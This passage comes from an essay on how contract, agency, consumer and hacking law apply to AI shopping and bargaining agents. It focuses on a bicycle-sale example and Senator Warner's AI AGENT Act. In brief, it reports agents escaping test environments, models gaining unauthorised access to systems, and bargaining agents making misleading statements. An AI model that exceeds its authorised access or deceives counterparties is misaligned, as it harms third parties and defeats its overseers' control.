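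The majority also held that the customers had wrongly assumed the exchange would work properly. This was not a mistake about a term of the contracts, so it did not make them void. Quoine therefore lost the contract claim, but the court rejected B2C2's separate claim that Quoine had held the bitcoins on trust.

The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, would have allowed Quoine to cancel the trades. He asked whether a reasonable trader who knew what had happened would have seen at once that a fundamental error had caused it, and Boonen's email showed that Boonen had. Mance wrote that "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", and that their users have not agreed to accept the results of an obvious breakdown. The majority answered that both sides had chosen to trade without reviewing each deal, so a court should not add a review afterwards.

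Mance's test would be easier to apply to AI agents. A language model may give different responses to the same message, and the people who trained it have never heard of the dealer. The majority's test could still work if courts looked at the person running the agent, whose knowledge the majority also considered relevant. In the earlier example, an agent buys a bicycle listed at $20 instead of $200. If the dealer told the agent to look for missing zeros, he set out to profit from mistakes and would probably lose. If he told it to buy anything cheap, he could argue that some sellers really do want $20. Under Mance's test, he would have to return the bicycle in both cases if the error was obvious.

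UNCITRAL offers countries an optional rule for such cases. A party cannot rely on an automated action that the other party could not reasonably have expected if it knew, or should have known, that the other party did not expect it. This rule would not help the dealer who sold the cracked bicycle, because the student had no reason to doubt the agent's answer. It might help him if the agent had offered her the bicycle for four cents, because she should have known that he did not expect that price.

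### What agency law adds

If a human salesman had lied to the student, the dealer would normally be liable, even if the dealer had forbidden it, because customers can reasonably assume that a salesman may answer questions about the goods. It is less clear whether software can be an agent in this legal sense. The American Law Institute's 2006 summary of agency law treats programs as tools of the people who use them. The dealer is liable either way, but the student could also sue a human salesman, while software has no money to pay damages.

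The student might also try to sue the company that supplied the agent. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) describes a case in which a court allowed discrimination claims against Workday, a supplier of hiring software, on the theory that its screening tool acted as an agent of the employers using it. The dealer and the supplier can agree on who pays, but their agreement does not bind the student. Since January 2026, California law has barred defendants who built, changed or used an AI from blaming it for the harm.

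Making the dealer liable gives him a reason to prevent lies, but he may not know how. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) doubts that the usual ways of managing human agents (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) will work on software that acts quickly, at great scale and for reasons nobody can interpret. A salesman who lies may lose his commission or his job, but an AI agent has neither to lose. Rewarding it for sales would, if anything, resemble the training that made some bargaining agents less honest. The dealer could monitor an AI agent more closely than a salesman by reading every message it sends, but not if it sends 10,000 a day.

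Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, are more optimistic because they think software needs different controls. They treat agency law as a list of harms to avoid, then look for engineering solutions. An agent usually acts on other systems through an API, an interface that accepts only certain requests. The dealer's sales system could refuse any price below $350, whatever the agent requested. For behaviour that an interface cannot control, they rely on training the model to follow human values. They argue that this training should include the duty of loyalty, which computer scientists have neglected.

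An interface can enforce a price much more reliably than it can stop a lie, because the system can check a number but not the meaning of a sentence. The dealer could make the agent answer questions about condition only by copying from the stock records. That would have protected the student, but an agent acting only for the dealer might still copy the most flattering line.

### Consumer law in the United States

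The FTC can treat the agent's answer as deceptive if it shows that the answer was likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that mattered to the purchase. It does not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, said on 25 September 2026 that existing law already covers companies' agents and that this was not the time for new laws. According to Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, Ferguson objected to describing agents as if they were people, because this lets companies avoid blame for what they caused. He said that when a tool does what someone told it to do, nobody asks what to do about the tool.

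That argument is strongest against the dealer, who deployed the agent. It is less clear how far Ferguson would apply it to the developer. In 2024 he opposed penalising Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews, arguing that the maker of a general tool should not be liable just because others could misuse it. The FTC cancelled its order against Rytr the following year. But by the end of September 2026 the FTC had reportedly opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the testing organisation METR, which covers agents that escaped from test environments.

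Ferguson also said that "audit trails tell the real story", and Zweifel-Keegan concludes that firms will in practice need detailed logs of who authorised a task and within what limits. These logs would also help the student if she could get access to them.

She cannot sue under the FTC Act, and the agency is unlikely to bring a case over one bicycle. State consumer laws fill much of this gap, since nearly all let individuals sue and some allow double or triple damages. The FTC is more useful when a firm misleads many people. In 2022 the home-buying company Opendoor agreed to pay $62 million after the FTC alleged that it had told homeowners they would make more by selling to it than on the open market, when most made less. The case shows that the law can protect people who sell to a better-informed company as well as people who buy from one.

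### Consumer law in the UK and the EU

A British student could usually return the bicycle for a refund if she complained within 90 days. British law also covers traders who buy from consumers, so the bicycle's first owner would have a claim if the dealer's agent had lied to her. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court.

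The law firm Bristows notes that the CMA published research on AI agents and a guide for businesses in March 2026. The guide is not law, but Davey and Derkacz say the CMA will treat agents as a priority and will not accept their autonomy or technical complexity as a mitigating factor. The CMA has since published a paper on how agents may affect competition, which Greenberg Traurig's *AI and Consumer Markets* calls a significant increase in scrutiny. The DRCF, a forum of UK regulators, warns that people may struggle to contest an agent's decision, such as a refusal to give a refund, if they cannot find out how it was made.

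In the EU, the student would have 14 days to return a bicycle bought online, without giving a reason. The dealer would also have to fix any defect present at delivery, normally for two years, though countries can allow a shorter period for used goods. EU rules mostly protect consumers who buy, so they would protect the first owner less.

These rights assume that a human does the shopping. *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* (Busch, 2026), a paper for the think tank CERRE, examines what happens when an agent does it. EU law requires the buyer to acknowledge explicitly that an order means paying, usually by clicking a labelled button. An agent that orders directly through an API bypasses the button, and it is unclear whether the agent can give this acknowledgement for its user. There is also little law on who pays if the agent buys the wrong thing or follows instructions that a fraudster planted.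 CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave the project support or input.

If the student's own agent had asked about the frame and believed a plain lie, a court would probably treat it as a lie to her. It is less clear how a court would treat an image altered so that software sees a different bicycle but a person notices nothing. Busch finds that EU law protects people from manipulative web design but gives their agents no equivalent protection.

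He proposes building consumer rights into the technical standards that agents use, so that an order without the required information would not go through. He also suggests requiring a person to confirm large purchases. In July 2026 he expected the European Commission to propose its Digital Fairness Act in the third quarter of that year, probably with targeted changes to existing laws. Any proposal would need approval from the European Parliament and the member states' governments.

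### Duties to say that one is an AI

Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required developers to design AI systems so that people who deal with them directly know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. In California, it has been illegal since 2019 to mislead someone about whether a bot is human in order to encourage a sale. Maine requires businesses to tell customers when they are dealing with a chatbot they might take for a human, while Utah generally requires this only if the customer asks.

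None of these duties would have required anyone to tell the student about the crack. A label might have made her more careful, but in the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, a chatbot with a prominent AI label was just as persuasive as one without. The duties also don't require anyone to disclose whom the agent works for. The first owner could learn that all five of the dealer's buyer accounts were AI agents and still think she had five independent offers.

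### When the bicycle breaks

If the frame snaps and the student breaks her wrist, she could also claim for the injury. A new EU directive on product liability makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault, and it treats software as a product. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. A court can presume that a product was defective if this is likely and the technical complexity of the case makes it excessively difficult to prove.

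She could argue that a sales agent is itself defective if it calls a dangerous frame safe. Its developer would reply that the agent only gave her wrong information, and the directive does not treat information as a product. Courts have not yet decided how to distinguish software from information.

The directive covers injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data, but not a purely financial loss such as paying $400 for a bicycle worth $60. American courts also generally refuse negligence and product liability claims when a product causes only financial loss. These laws would therefore help few of the people who lose money to trading, pricing or bargaining agents.

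### Laws that depend on intent

To win a claim for fraud, which can bring punitive damages, the student would have to prove that the dealer knew the statement was false or did not care whether it was true. The dealer knew about the crack but not about the statement. The agent had access to both facts, but the law has no settled way of deciding whether software knows anything. The problem is worse in a criminal case, where prosecutors must prove intent beyond reasonable doubt.

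The same difficulty arises with hacking. Suppose the dealer tells his agent to find out the lowest prices sellers will accept, and the agent breaks into a marketplace's database and reads them. The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to someone who "intentionally" gets into a computer without authorisation. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) says that a person who knowingly did this would clearly commit a crime, but that the question is harder when an agent pursues its goal by means nobody authorised.

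*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) notes that soon after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during security tests. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee that autumn that hacking laws are poorly suited to such cases. Zweifel-Keegan reports that Ohm agrees agents do not act independently of their creators. But the statute requires intentional access, and a developer may have intended only to run a test.

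Intent becomes easier to prove over time. If ten customers complain about false descriptions and the dealer leaves the agent running, he can hardly claim ignorance. The Singapore Court of Appeal likewise considered what a program's user learned after setting it up, and treated deliberately ignoring the obvious as knowledge. But if customers never discover the lies, or never complain, the dealer could remain ignorant for years.

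The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose judging AI by objective standards of conduct, without looking for intentions it may not have. This suits compensation well, since a warranty claim already requires no proof of intent. It is harder to justify for prison sentences, which normally depend on a guilty mind.

### When the agent doesn't lie

The dealer's agent told no lies in the original sale at $165, and its bargaining was probably lawful in all of these places. The main gap in existing law is that a more skilful agent can take most of the gain from a deal without doing anything a court would recognise as a wrong.

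English courts treat silence much as the US Supreme Court did in *Laidlaw v. Organ*. In *Smith v Hughes* (1871), a racehorse trainer bought oats that he thought were old, but they were new and he had no use for them. The judges said that a seller who merely stays silent about a buyer's mistake of this kind has not deceived him. In 2008 an English court upheld a settlement over a delayed ship even though one side had used the wrong date to calculate what it was owed, and the other had noticed and kept quiet.

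Courts usually don't correct an unfair price either. American judges can refuse to enforce an unconscionable contract but rarely do so over price alone, and EU rules on unfair terms generally exclude the price if the contract states it clearly. The first owner could have refused the sale, so it probably wouldn't count as an unfair practice under the FTC's test. Busch points out that the EU's ban on manipulative AI is vague and untested on shopping agents. The ban also requires significant harm, and a $35 loss on a bicycle probably doesn't qualify.

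Existing law can apply to agents that exploit less-informed people, because these agents often gain their advantage by misleading them. In experiments by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, agents that knew both sides' limits often made statements that were technically true but misleading. EU consumer law can treat such statements as deceptive even if they are factually accurate. American courts tend to regard a false "I can't go above $150" as ordinary bargaining, but in 1952 the highest court in Massachusetts let a tenant sue a landlord who had invented a rival offer to raise the rent. An agent that invents a cheaper bicycle to bargain down a seller creates the same legal risk.

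An agent that only predicts well, waits until Friday and makes the right offer takes no such risk. The law requires more openness from someone who acts for you, such as an estate agent selling your house. But the dealer's agent acts for the dealer, and a human employee who told the bicycle's owner about the dealer's $250 limit would breach a duty to the dealer.

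## Proposed registration, identification and loyalty duties

American law leaves it unclear whether software can owe anyone loyalty. The AI AGENT Act, a bill in the US Senate, would give many shopping agents a *duty of loyalty*, a legal duty to act in someone else's interest and not to profit at that person's expense. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, released a draft on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill on 21 July as S. 5051. Its full name is the Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act, because Warner also wants to stop large platforms from shutting out agents that compete with their own.

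### What the bill would require

The *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, the June text from the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026), would require platforms that had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year to let each user appoint an AI agent to shop, post and manage settings "on the same terms as a user". Warner calls this a *custodial user agent*, meaning software that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large platform on the user's behalf.

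An agent's provider would have to register with the FTC before the agent used a platform's interface. The FTC could accept the provider's own statement that it complies, and the FTC or an approved certifier would have 180 days to evaluate it. A dishonest provider could apparently operate for six months before anyone checked.

| Duty of the agent | Example for someone buying a bicycle |
|---|---|
| Not to benefit at the user's expense, cause her foreseeable harm, or act against her directions or reasonable expectations | It may not choose a dearer bicycle because the seller pays it a commission |
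| To use her data only for the task | It may tell a shop her height but may not sell her spending limit |
| To act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person | It should check the frame size before paying |
| To keep real-time records that she can see | She can find out what it did on the site |
| To pass its authority to another company's agent only with her specific, revocable consent, and only if that agent owes her the same duties | An outside agent that inspects photographs for cracks needs her approval |

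Users could not waive these duties, so a clause in the small print letting an agent favour its business partners would have no effect. The draft prohibits conduct that benefits "the custodial user agent", which is software, but a commission would go to the company behind it. A court would probably treat the two as the same. If it did not, the ban on foreseeable harm should still cover a shopper who overpaid.

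The FTC could remove a provider from the register or seek fines, counting each affected user as a separate violation. Fines under the FTC Act can exceed $50,000 per violation, so a fault that affected 10,000 users could in theory cost a provider over $500 million. The draft gives users no right to sue.

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes the same main parts in the introduced bill: a right to appoint an agent, open interfaces, duties that users cannot waive, and registration. Warner therefore seems to have kept the draft's design. The U.S. Senate's record of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) lists him as its only sponsor and shows that it went to the Commerce Committee. The bill has almost no time left, because it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

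Its prospects after that are uncertain. Warner's related bill on switching between online communications services, the U.S. Senate's *S. 1634* (2025), had a Republican co-sponsor, Josh Hawley. But Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley's support for new AI rules as at odds with much of his party and the White House. A Republican objection also blocked an AI safety bill of Warner's around the end of September, according to Belmore's *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (2026). Another bill that would stop large platforms from discriminating against outside services returned to the Senate in June. Earlier versions had died amid strong opposition from the technology industry, according to Roll Call's *Online competition measure again draws industry opposition* (2026).

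### Whom the duty of loyalty protects

The duty of loyalty protects the agent's user. The other party to a deal benefits from it only if they have a loyal agent too.

Suppose a very large online store uses an AI agent to negotiate the price of its bicycles. The store would accept $300 for one model, and a shopper would pay up to $450 for it. The agent acts for the store, so it is not a custodial user agent and owes her no duty of loyalty.

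| How she buys | What the Act would change | What it would leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| She bargains with the store's agent herself | Nothing | The agent may still work out her limit and hold out for $440 |
| She sends her own agent | The store has to admit it. Her agent may not accept a bad price in return for a commission, or sell her limit | The store's agent may still be the better bargainer |
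| She authorises the store's own assistant to shop for her | The assistant has to serve her interests, even at the store's expense | The store still sets its prices |

The store could avoid the duty in the last row by calling its assistant a sales agent, as long as the customer placed the order herself and never authorised the assistant to act for her. The assistant could still recommend bicycles, discuss her budget and agree a price, and she might trust it just as much.

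The Act could even help the other side when she sells. If she lists her old bicycle on a marketplace with more than 50 million users, the dealer is a user too. *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), the summary of the bill from Senator Mark Warner's office, refers to customers "whether they be individuals or businesses". The marketplace would have to admit the dealer's agent, and that agent would have to serve the dealer. In the experiments by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, untrained agents that knew the other side's limit often gave away most of the gain. A legal duty to users would give a provider another reason to train its agents not to do this.

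The draft gives counterparties a little protection. A platform could exclude an agent that repeatedly helps with fraud, and federal agencies would form a working group on the damage agents do through fraud, misuse or mistakes. However, the group's task is to prevent harm to "businesses and the Government", which leaves out a private person selling a bicycle. The agent's records would not help her much either, because only the agent's user has a right to see them, and the user may tell the agent to delete them. A dealer could have his agent routinely delete every conversation, although he could not legally destroy evidence once he expected a lawsuit.

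An agent cannot be loyal to both sides of a sale, but it can be loyal to one and honest with the other. American lawyers already have to serve their clients, but may not knowingly make a false statement of an important fact to anyone else. Their rules usually tolerate bluffing about how much a client would pay, so a similar duty for agents would still allow "I can't go above $150", but would prohibit claims about a second bicycle that doesn't exist. Existing law often prohibits such claims too, but a duty in the Act would let the FTC remove the agent from the register. The draft could also easily require the agent to keep records of its conversations for a year.

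### Whether anyone could check

In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, Ellen Goodman (2026), a law professor at Rutgers, doubts that the technology exists to enforce the Act. She argues that even a well-meaning provider may be unable to keep an agent faithful, because small errors can compound over a long task. She also points out that nobody can yet get a reliable record of why an agent made a choice. The draft requires records only of what the agent did, which are easier to get. But if a log showed that an agent paid $440 for one bicycle and ignored another at $400, a reader couldn't tell from it whether the agent had a good reason.

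Her other worry is that an agent has to guess what its user wants. People care about price, quality, status and ethics, and their wishes can conflict. If the agent buys the $440 bicycle because it wrongly thinks the user wants a lighter one, and the seller happens to pay a commission, an honest mistake looks the same as disloyalty.

A regulator with many records could often tell honest mistakes from favouritism. Suppose sellers who pay commission supply a fifth of the suitable bicycles. If the agent's mistakes are honest, those sellers should receive about a fifth of the mistaken purchases. If they receive three-fifths, the agent probably favours them. No single shopper could see this pattern, so the duty of loyalty depends heavily on the FTC or a certifier looking for it.

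Goodman does not think the missing technology rules out the proposal, since governments can push companies to develop ways of auditing their systems. She is also concerned that a president could use the FTC to put pressure on a company by threatening its registration. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to fire the commissioners of independent agencies, and a provider that lost its registration would lose its right to use any large platform.

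Unlike a ban on deception, the bill would require an agent to put its user first and create a right to bring an agent into a store. Both provisions would depend on the FTC, whose chair, Ferguson, considers new laws premature. He has a point about deception, which the FTC can already punish.

Davis Wright Tremaine describes a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive room than she expected. The bill does not settle whether she, the hotel, the booking site or the agent's provider should bear the loss, or when an agent's purchase binds its user.

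### What an agent's ID would tell a counterparty

The draft calls for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to find or develop standards for proving that an agent is registered and has its user's permission. An agent would probably attach a digitally signed statement to its requests, which the platform could check automatically. The platform would learn a good deal from this statement, but the counterparty needs different facts.

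| Fact about the agent | Who could vouch for it | Whether the draft would reveal it to someone selling a bicycle |
|---|---|---|
| Its provider has registered | The FTC | Only if the marketplace passed it on |
| Its user has authorised the purchase | The user, through a signed permission | Only if the marketplace passed it on |
| Who its principal is | A bank, government or marketplace that has checked the person's identity | No |
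| Whether other bidders have the same principal | The marketplace | No |
| Whether it tells the truth | Nobody in advance, though complaints could help | No |

The bicycle's owner would benefit most from knowing which offers come from the same principal, and she does not need the dealer's name for this. The marketplace could give each principal a random code that stays the same within one listing and changes for the next. She would see that offers 1 to 4 came from code K7, but could not use the code to track the dealer's activity on other listings.

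For this to work, the marketplace has to know which accounts belong to the same person, which normally means checking everyone's identity. The dealer could still open accounts in his relatives' names, though that is slower and riskier than using invented names. The marketplace would also hold more personal data, which thieves could steal and governments could demand.

An ID system also does not help a marketplace detect agents that carry no ID. If a dealer's program pretends to be a person, the marketplace cannot identify it by its missing ID as long as real people have none either. The marketplace could treat every account without an ID as suspicious, but people would then have to prove that they are human to sell a bicycle.

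Small developers might suffer most from registration. Under the draft, a person who runs an agent only for herself is a provider. A programmer whose home-made agent ordered her groceries through a large store's interface would have to register with a federal agency and keep real-time records of her own shopping. A short online form would make registering a minor nuisance, but the government would still have a list of people who run their own agents.

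Certification is voluntary and likely to cost more, but a certified provider gets the benefit of the doubt in any dispute with the FTC. If an assessment cost $50,000, a company with a million users would pay 5 cents per user, while one with 1,000 users would pay $50 per user. To limit conflicts of interest, the draft excludes any certifier that is owned or controlled by a single agent provider or large platform, or gets most of its revenue from one.

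Warner's bill would reward registration with access to platforms. Kevin Werbach of the Wharton School would instead limit the liability of those who register. This could attract firms, such as those in freight or finance, whose agents don't operate on large platforms. Registered agents would be easier to trace, but the people they harmed might recover less in damages.

Limited liability would also give dealers little reason to register in the cases where ordinary participants most need a register. A firm whose agent could cause $10 million of damage would register to cap its losses at $1 million. But a dealer who takes an extra $35 from each of a thousand sellers hardly ever faces a claim, so a cap is worth almost nothing to him. To reach such a dealer, the register would have to be compulsory, or marketplaces would have to refuse unregistered agents. Anyone who did register in return for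 the cap should have to carry insurance up to that amount, so that an injured person could collect up to that amount.

### Whether a store may refuse a buyer's agent

Loyal agents are of little use if stores can block them. *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the main American case on this issue, concerns an assistant in Perplexity's web browser that shops on Amazon for its users.

Perplexity kept sending its AI agents onto Amazon's systems after Amazon told it to stop. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken federal and Californian hacking laws and ordered it to keep its agents off those systems. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), she relied on *Power Ventures*, an earlier case in which the Ninth Circuit ruled against a company that kept using Facebook with users' permission after Facebook had told it to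 stop. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a rival that weakens its advertising and upselling.

The appeals court suspended her order and then cancelled it on 4 August. The opinion, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), describes how the assistant takes screenshots in the user's browser and sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that, because the assistant works this way, the judges held that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon. They also said that a ban "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

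This is narrower than a right to send an agent. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) notes that the court decided a new question on the facts presented. Amazon might win against an agent that logged in from its provider's computers while the user's laptop was off. The court also decided only whether Amazon was likely to win under the hacking laws, so the ruling does not require Amazon to let anyone in.

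MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place on 10 September. Amazon has since filed an amended complaint, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). The complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what its own servers showed, which could matter because the case depended on such details. Amazon has also blocked Meta's Muse, and stores can try to keep agents out with software even when they cannot win a court order against them.

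Warner's draft would change this for the largest platforms. Any fees they charged agents would have to be proportionate to the cost and risk of serving them, and they could not redesign an interface to keep agents out. If a platform's own agent used a special connection, rivals would be entitled to an equivalent one. Smaller stores could still refuse every agent.

A large store could also refuse an agent that failed its security standards, and the break-in at Hugging Face shows that stores would sometimes have good reason to do so. The store would have to report the refusal to the FTC and give the provider time to fix the problem, provisionally 14 days in the draft. The provider could appeal, but the FTC could overrule the store only if the refusal was arbitrary or unsupported by the evidence. A store that found a plausible security problem in mid-November could keep a rival's agent out for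 most of the Christmas season.

The draft does not mention prices, and "the same terms as a user" is a weak safeguard when users see different prices. Suppose a store charges people between $400 and $440 for the same bicycle. It could charge $440 to everyone who sends an agent and truthfully say that some users pay that much. Detecting this would require comparing matched shoppers with and without agents.

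The bill also assumes that agents will use an interface built for them. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill does not address agents that operate the user's own browser, as Perplexity's does. Forter reports that most agent orders go through stores' ordinary web pages. Unless the law or the stores push agents towards the new interfaces, many may keep using those pages without registering.

Congress and regulators have opened closed networks before. Goodman cites the rules that let Americans connect their own equipment to the telephone network and keep their numbers when they change providers. She also notes that the European Union has struggled to enforce similar duties against Apple and Meta. The European experience is probably the better guide, because a store whose pages change every day is much more complex than a telephone number.

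### Who would get a good agent

Even if every store admitted every agent, some people would still have worse agents than others. The draft's duty of care requires only what an ordinarily prudent person would do. A cheap agent that bargains no better than its user would probably meet that standard, even when the store's agent bargains far better than both.

People who trade rarely also have little reason to pay for a better agent. In Project Deal, the stronger model sold the same item for $2.68 more on average. If that gap held elsewhere, someone who sold 20 things a year would gain about $54 from the better model, while a dealer who sold 2,000 would gain more than $5,000. If the model cost $20 a month, or $240 a year, only the dealer would come out ahead by buying it.

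The duty of loyalty might widen this gap. Advertisers fund many free online services, but the draft would stop agents from using personal data for advertising. Davis Wright Tremaine expects providers to turn to subscriptions and other sources of income. Some people who would have had a free agent with divided loyalties might then have none. That could leave them worse off, since even an agent that sometimes favours its sponsors may find a better price than a shopper who checks only one store.

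A marketplace could spread the cost by giving every buyer and seller the same capable agent and funding it from commissions. The woman selling one bicycle would then have as good a negotiator as the dealer, unless he brought a better one of his own. But the marketplace earns its commission only if she sells, so it might prefer an agent that talks her into accepting $165 today over one that waits for $190. The duty of loyalty would help her most here, because the marketplace would be running an agent she had authorised. The marketplace would have to keep her limit secret from the dealer's agent and advise her to wait if waiting would probably earn her more.
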